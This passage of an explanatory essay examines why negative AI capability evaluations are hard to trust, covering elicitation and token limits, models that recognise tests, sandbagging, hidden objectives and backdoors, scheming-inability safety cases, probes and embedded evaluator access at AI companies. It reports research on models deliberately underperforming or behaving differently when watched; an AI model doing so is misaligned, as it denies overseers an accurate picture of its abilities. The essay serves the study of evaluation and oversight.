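In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these in-house results with METR's chart. He put the September frontier at 26.7 hours, which he calculated to be 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's at 80% success. That implies in-house horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend would predict. He concluded that such forecasts, including those that expect superintelligence soon, badly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

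Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons; METR did not measure it. METR's top figure two months later was 27 hours, but for 50% success. The corresponding 80% horizon must be shorter, probably by several times, so his conversion seems to have produced too high a figure. The 26.7 hours is also for the best system anywhere. When Naam instead compared each company's in-house figure with an estimate for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

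The choice of 80% also widens the gap. A curve like METR's, drawn through Naam's 12 minutes and the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, puts OpenAI's in-house 50% horizon at about two hours. That is roughly one-thirteenth of METR's best result, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133 times.

One likely reason for the rest of the gap is that METR and the companies mean different things by an hour. METR's tasks are self-contained, with full instructions and a clear test of success, and METR compares its human experts to new hires or freelancers who do not know the project. OpenAI's times are for researchers who do the job every day. Lewis cites a METR comparison in which METR's own engineers completed maintenance tasks on its code about ten times as fast as outside contractors given the same tasks. If the same factor applied at OpenAI, a task that takes a researcher two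 hours would count as 20 hours by METR's measure, and most of the gap would disappear. One organisation's maintenance work is weak evidence for such a large correction, but even a factor of three or four would matter.

METR also expects its tasks to be easier for AI than ordinary work. It describes them as "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score. In its earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam similarly argues that the need for automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems. But he and METR disagree about whether a trend on clean tasks is a sound basis for predicting progress on messy ones.

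Some workplace tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the replies to his essay. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find an effect that does not exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible whatever their length, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore reduce the 80% horizon to minutes while barely changing the 50% horizon.

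The slow growth between June and October is harder to explain away, because a fixed difference between two clocks would not affect it. The tasks may have changed, though. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If people hand over messier three-hour tasks as soon as agents master the tidy ones, the success rate on three-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents improve. A company could check this by giving each new model the same set of past requests. Anthropic's figures might help too, but the company has published less detail than OpenAI and redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

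Hong (2026) describes a small workplace trial in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch gave six models tasks from its staff's actual work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff do this work themselves, so they were well placed to see where the models fell short.

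## Can testing show that a system lacks a capability?

The six models that fell short in Epoch's workplace trial might have done better with other prompts, tools or limits. Any failed test leaves that possibility open, so a failure is weaker evidence about capability than a success.

### Failures that more effort reversed

Better elicitation sometimes changes the results completely. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

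Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might rely less on such software. But recent models depend heavily on how much computation evaluators let them use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied how many tokens models could use on each hacking task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. One test simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

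Testing with a low token limit can miss capabilities, and it saves fairly little money per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are each run many times.

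Other changes have smaller effects. In the robot-control tests of *OpenRUA* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of attempts at medium reasoning effort and 69.0% at high effort. With 200 attempts at each setting, some of that difference could be luck.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token limits than usual on five benchmarks. The average gains varied widely:

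| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

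The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models stopped improving early while newer ones generally kept improving, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may hide more of what this year's can do. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already generous.

On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit, which looks more like a real ceiling. But letting the models submit several answers and counting the best one raised their success rate by about 14 points, so a plateau with one elicitation method doesn't rule out gains from another.

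Scoring a model on the best of several answers makes sense when the user can tell which one works, as a hacker usually can. A patient given three different treatment plans usually doesn't know which would work, so the model's first answer is a better measure of what it can do for her.

Extra computation doesn't always help, even when a model seems to need it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A substantially higher limit brought only a negligible improvement. To find out whether a token limit caused a failure, evaluators have to raise the limit and rerun the test.

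### Three hundred failures in a row

Suppose evaluators have found the best set-up they can, and the model still fails every time. If it has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, it will fail all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

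p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail all 300 about 5% of the time.

An upper limit of 1% is not very reassuring if an attacker can easily keep trying. At that success rate, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a success, which would cost $30 million at AISI's average of $10 a run.

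Three hundred runs can also provide much less evidence than 300 independent attempts. Suppose the evaluators ran 30 tasks ten times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, as it did for GPT-5 on many of METR's two-hour tasks, they effectively have 30 results, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 10%. If the grader recognises only half of the model's successes, the upper limit after 300 apparent failures is 2% instead of 1%, even when the attempts are independent.

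The calculation applies only to tasks and conditions like those in the sample. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model with a limit of 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 runs in which it had to build a circuit simulation, because it kept using up the tokens before it had written anything. In a small comparison on two tasks, doubling the limit raised the passes from 1 of 8 runs to 4 of 4. More runs at the lower limit would have given a more precise pass rate for that limit, but would not have shown what the model could do with more tokens.

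### Cases outside the sample

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out when test results can support a claim about untested cases. If evaluators draw their tests at random from the same source as the tasks the model will face, the average test result estimates the model's average performance on those tasks, however the model works inside. If people will use the model in 20 unrelated settings, evaluators need roughly 20 times as many tests as for one setting, or fewer if the settings overlap.

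Claims about every possible case are much harder to support. A task with 30 on-off settings has about a billion versions. If a model succeeds only on one block of 201 neighbouring versions, and evaluators don't know where the block is, a million tests have at most about a 19% chance of hitting it. If they all miss, the evaluators see a million failures, just as they would if the model could not do any version of the task. The arithmetic is the same in the reverse case that Wu and colleagues present, where a system that looks perfect has a few hidden errors.

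The proof shows that black-box tests cannot rule out abilities scattered like this without an assumption that links tested cases to untested ones. It doesn't show that real models have such abilities.

For some simple systems, a few tests can reveal how the system behaves on untested inputs. Suppose a program is meant to report whether an odd number of switches in a certain group are on, and its only possible fault is that it checks the wrong group. A faulty program will be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the fault. Nobody has an equally strict rule for language models, and their abilities are so uneven that it is risky to infer failure on one task from failure on another.

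### Models that recognise tests

The gap between tested and untested cases matters more if a model can distinguish tests from real use. Two models could give identical answers in every test even though one lacks an ability and the other has it but shows it only in real use. An evaluator could not tell from black-box results which model she has, and more tests of the same kind would not help. A model might act differently in tests for an innocent reason, such as extra caution when a request looks artificial, or it might deliberately underperform.

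Researchers measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which are which. They often report AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues tried this on nine models with 1,000 transcripts. The scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

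Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest. Weak elicitation can also lower scores on tests of recognition. Asking every model the same questions, instead of the most effective ones for each, lowered the scores by up to 0.08.

A model that can recognise a test when asked might not think about it unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be being tested during simulated research work at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason in writing first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% with written reasoning.

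These counts miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on its measure of such remarks, but could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Opus 4.6 also had the highest score of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that analysis of the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts.

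Later models also remark on being tested, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. There is less evidence that recognising a test changes the results much. In May 2026, Anthropic found "concerning hints" of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.8, but its effects on behaviour appeared modest. Recognition is therefore a reason to trust a negative result less, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

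Making tests more realistic helps to some extent to keep models from recognizing them. Souly and colleagues imitated the tools and messages of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and gave models ordinary programming tasks. When the models had to pick the test out of a pair of transcripts, most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the tasks gave models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, all of them found the tests more suspicious than real use. A realistic setting cannot hide that a task is unusual, and tests for dangerous abilities often involve tasks that hardly anyone gives a model in practice.

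### An argument from inability

Developers still use a model's failure on tests to argue that it is safe. *Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), sets out what this argument assumes: that evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model failing their test tasks cannot do the real task by some other route, and that their elicitation is good enough for the threat they have in mind.

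Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
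2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

Requiring two abilities gives the argument some protection against mistakes. If the tests have a 10% chance of wrongly ruling out each ability, and the two errors are independent, the chance of both errors is 1%. But a single cause, such as weak elicitation throughout, could produce both errors and raise that chance to nearly 10%.

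Six reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's argument. They judged that the tests gave "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in actual use. The tests covered a narrow range of situations and overlapped with each other. DeepMind also had not made clear what tools and stored information the model would have in actual use, so the reviewers could not tell whether it had the same ones during the tests.

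The reviewers also challenged the first premise, since severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage before anyone stops it, though they don't show that a model could plan such an event unnoticed.

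The argument would also go out of date, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are trying to increase it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held. They judged the argument by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, though they did not know whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision. Exploratory research would need to meet a lower standard.

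### Fine-tuning and safety margins

A developer can more easily defend a narrower claim, such as that people with ordinary access to a model could not use it for a particular attack. To support that claim, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than the attackers can, rather than find the most it could ever do.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle show that a system lacks a capability. Evaluators could fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. Even with this advantage, Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall short, and evaluators lose the advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. They also think the approach helps little with a model acting on its own, because the model might find uses for its abilities that no evaluator discovered.

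Fine-tuning is the best answer so far to weak elicitation. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger says he would not rely on tests without fine-tuning for advanced models, because such tests assume that the model makes a genuine attempt. He has much more confidence in training the model directly on the task. For example, evaluators could write questions about biological weapons, split them at random into two halves, fine-tune the model on the correct answers to one half and test it on the other. Hubinger thinks evaluators can probably trust such tests until models are well beyond human ability.

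*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on correct answers as a strong method that can recover hidden abilities from a small number of demonstrations. The training might instead teach the model something new, in which case evaluators would overestimate what it could already do and be too cautious.

But somebody has to supply the correct answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't write training examples of a kind of security flaw they haven't discovered. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade attempts, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds during training. Hubinger suggests starting with weaker solutions that people can produce, then using reinforcement learning to look for better ones. This could extend the method somewhat beyond human ability, as long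 as people or programs can still recognise a better solution.

A safety margin allows for elicitation methods that evaluators failed to find. Suppose a model has an 80% time horizon of two hours and a dangerous project would take an expert 200 hours. If extra computation multiplied the horizon by seven, as in AISI's tests, the horizon would still be only 14 hours.

Even a margin that looks large may be too small, because an attacker may accept a success rate far below 80%. On a curve like METR's with β at 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of two hours has a 5% chance of completing a task of about 300 hours. That extrapolation is too long to trust very far, but it shows that the margin has to reflect the success rate an attacker would accept.

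Some developers' safety policies leave a safety margin by testing for an easier ability that should appear before a dangerous one. If the model lacks the easier ability, the developer assumes it is safe to continue until the next round of tests. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two abilities might appear together, or that the dangerous one might appear between rounds. Testing more often reduces the risk that the dangerous ability appears between rounds, but not the risk that both appear together.

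Comparison with an earlier model can also support a limited claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Ranking two models is easier than finding the upper limit of what one can do, and it replaces part of that harder task. The comparison depends on the earlier assessment being right and on equally good elicitation of both models. A model that is no better overall can still be better at a specific dangerous task, so Anthropic would still need to test dangerous abilities individually.

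## Does access to the system's internals, or to the company that built it, help?

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 may be right, but readers of the system card have to trust Anthropic for most of the evidence. An outside evaluator could check more of it with access to the models' weights and activations, or to the company's records and staff. Access to a model lets evaluators see some of the computation behind its answers, while access to a company lets them see how people use its models, including unreleased ones. Neither makes evaluators better at the tasks they are judging, although one line of research tries to let the judge use what the model knows.

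### What answers alone do not reveal

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access cannot do a rigorous job. Auditors have too many possible inputs to test, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss flaws such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

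Black-box auditors cannot examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison. The model may be unable to explain it, may have been trained to refuse, or may have produced an answer that a separate filter blocked. The auditor sees the same refusal in each case, but the cause matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

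With white-box access, an auditor can use the gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would help defeat a safeguard, instead of trying changes blindly. She can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. If she also has the training data, she can check whether the model had already seen the test questions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The same test works on systems with very different internals, and the paper argues that the results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice. The second advantage has shrunk now that models can often recognise tests. The paper also points out that stronger access carries more risk. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by letting auditors run any computation they like on a model without being able to copy its weights.

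Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and asked four teams, who did not know this, to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the experiment used only one model and cannot show whether the weights or the data helped more.

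### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple program that tries to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations *h* for each. They then choose numbers *w* and *b* so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information that separates true from false, whatever the model says in its answer.

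Mallen and Belrose tried this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), with models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Their best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging for weak judges, who can label easy questions but not hard ones. But the researchers had an answer key for the hard questions, so they could confirm that the probe worked. They had also planted the errors by fine-tuning, which may have left the original knowledge unusually easy to find.

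Probes are less dependable when someone is trying to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones they were. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising but not conclusive. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

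White-box access helps establish the limits of a model's abilities mainly because it allows fine-tuning. Probes can also provide useful evidence when they find knowledge the model did not show, but they may miss such knowledge by looking for the wrong pattern.

### Asking the model

Evaluators can also ask a model what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success at tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most models' predictions separated likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

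Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct where evaluators can check results. If a model predicts success 80% of the time and succeeds 50% of the time, they can discount its next prediction. On tasks that nobody can grade, they can't tell whether the same discount applies. A model that deliberately hides an ability would also presumably not report having it.

Models' descriptions of their own workings are also unreliable. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the answer's rough size and another computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude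 Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. That is well above chance, so models have some access to their own states, but detection is too infrequent for an evaluator to rely on. Newer models may do better.

### The vault and the camera

A model's internals would help a weak judge most if they let her learn information that the model has and she lacks. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) used a story about a guarded vault to explain the difficulty of doing this.

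An AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond. Its locks and machinery are too complicated for the owner to follow, so she relies on a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show under a given plan, and the owner picks plans whose forecasts show the diamond in place. One plan would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast for this plan also shows the diamond in place, but to forecast that correctly, the predictor may have had to represent the thief, the picture and the missing diamond.

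The owner would like to ask whether the diamond is still there. She could train another program, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's activations. She would label many cases in which she is sure of the answer and reward the reporter for matching her labels. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports that.
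- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

The translator and the simulator agree whenever the camera shows what really happened. When the picture hides a theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. The owner wants the translator, but she can't use her labels to select it, and they may even favour the simulator. If she missed tampering in 10 of her 10,000 labelled cases, the translator matches 99.9% of her labels and the simulator matches all of them.

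The same thing could happen with the system that detects cancers no doctor can see. If its developers use doctors' labels to train it to explain scans, it may learn to report what a doctor would see, even if its activations contain information about the hidden tumour.

More cameras or AI assistants would help the owner label harder cases correctly, but a clever enough theft could still fool her. Other proposals try to make the simulator harder to learn, for example by penalising reporters that do a lot of computation. This penalty is meant to favour the translator, which can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the video. ARC replied that the predictor might use concepts so unlike human ones that translating them takes more computation than imitating a person. Requiring consistent answers doesn't solve the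 problem either, because a person who has been fooled can still answer consistently.

ARC rejected a proposal if it could describe a plausible case in which training would still produce the simulator. In early 2022 it ran a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for promising ideas, but none was a full solution. ARC later worked on detecting when a predictor expects a normal-looking video for an abnormal reason. Mallen and Belrose tested a version of this method on their own models, which flagged untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95. But an abnormal reason can be harmless, so someone still has to investigate each warning.

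The general problem remains unsolved. Its worst case may never arise, since the predictor in a real system may use concepts close enough to ours for a simple probe to read. But the evidence for that comes from questions with known answers, and the owner of the vault needs the probe to work on questions whose answers she can't check.

### Asking the staff

The company that built a model has a lot of evidence about its abilities that isn't in the weights. Its employees use the model for months on real work, and companies have used employees' opinions to judge what a model can do.

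In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of staff who used the model. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

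A small survey of employees leaves as much room for error as a short run of failed tests. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answer no to a question, up to about 14% of the staff could still believe the answer is yes, at 95% confidence.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

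METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

Other figures on staff productivity suggest very large gains. Anthropic reported that employees rated themselves about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls this very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the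 productivity gain.

Such impressions matter more when the tests become too easy to measure further progress. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, but was less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check a company's judgement more thoroughly if they see what its employees see. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. The company would rather let evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees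 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require certain redactions.

METR had worked with much less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

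They agree because of another argument from inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its own case with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than believed among its limitations.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups of assessors, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals, mainly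 for OpenAI's researchers.

These terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

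Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms he quotes from Apollo, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers then at least know where the gap is.

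### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The most detailed result from company access so far is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

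Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

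| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The middle row partly reflects Lewis's objection that equal steps on such an index may not be equal steps in ability. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate shifts when METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

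METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so a year later. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 quite well. It is harder to reconcile with METR's claim that AI now causes most of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that claim.

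Cotra works out what a doubling in the rate of AI progress would imply if AI caused it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The rate of progress is the sum of growth in training compute, *c*, and improvement in algorithms, *s*. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, the new rate for algorithms is 2(*s* + *c*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times the old one. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so researchers' effective labour must rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

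In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her calculated figure. But employees voted with emoji on the company's messaging system, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is also so uncertain that many poll results would have looked consistent with it. The calculation does show that people can work much faster while overall progress speeds up much less.

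### Access and evidence

METR's findings mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly explain. The public version of the August report put the speed-up below two. The private version expressed less confidence in this, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that they had.

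Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the evidence from public models alone was consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Evidence from unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely. Black-box testing of released models could not have provided that evidence.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. The distinction in its title is fair, because access lets an evaluator look for evidence, but readers can weigh only what she can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where the redactions mattered, and even those who saw the hidden evidence could interpret much of it in more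 than one way. Readers are like Goldman's novice, who has an expert's conclusion but cannot follow the argument.

Outsiders who rely on METR's assessment have to consider whether METR is independent and whether it saw enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the assessment team while that person was in discussions about the project. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

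These are good reasons to want more evaluators and firmer rights, but weaker reasons to dismiss the findings, since METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own threshold and criticised the redactions while acknowledging that it could lose future access as a result. Lorica (2026) lists most of the same limitations in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and still considers the central finding significant.

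METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's records for their scores. Those scores come from well-specified tasks, and the benchmarks are close to saturation.

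## Can AI assistance make human judgement good enough?

Even full access to a model does not close the gap in ability between it and the people judging it. Researchers in scalable oversight try to compensate for this, mostly by giving people AI assistance.

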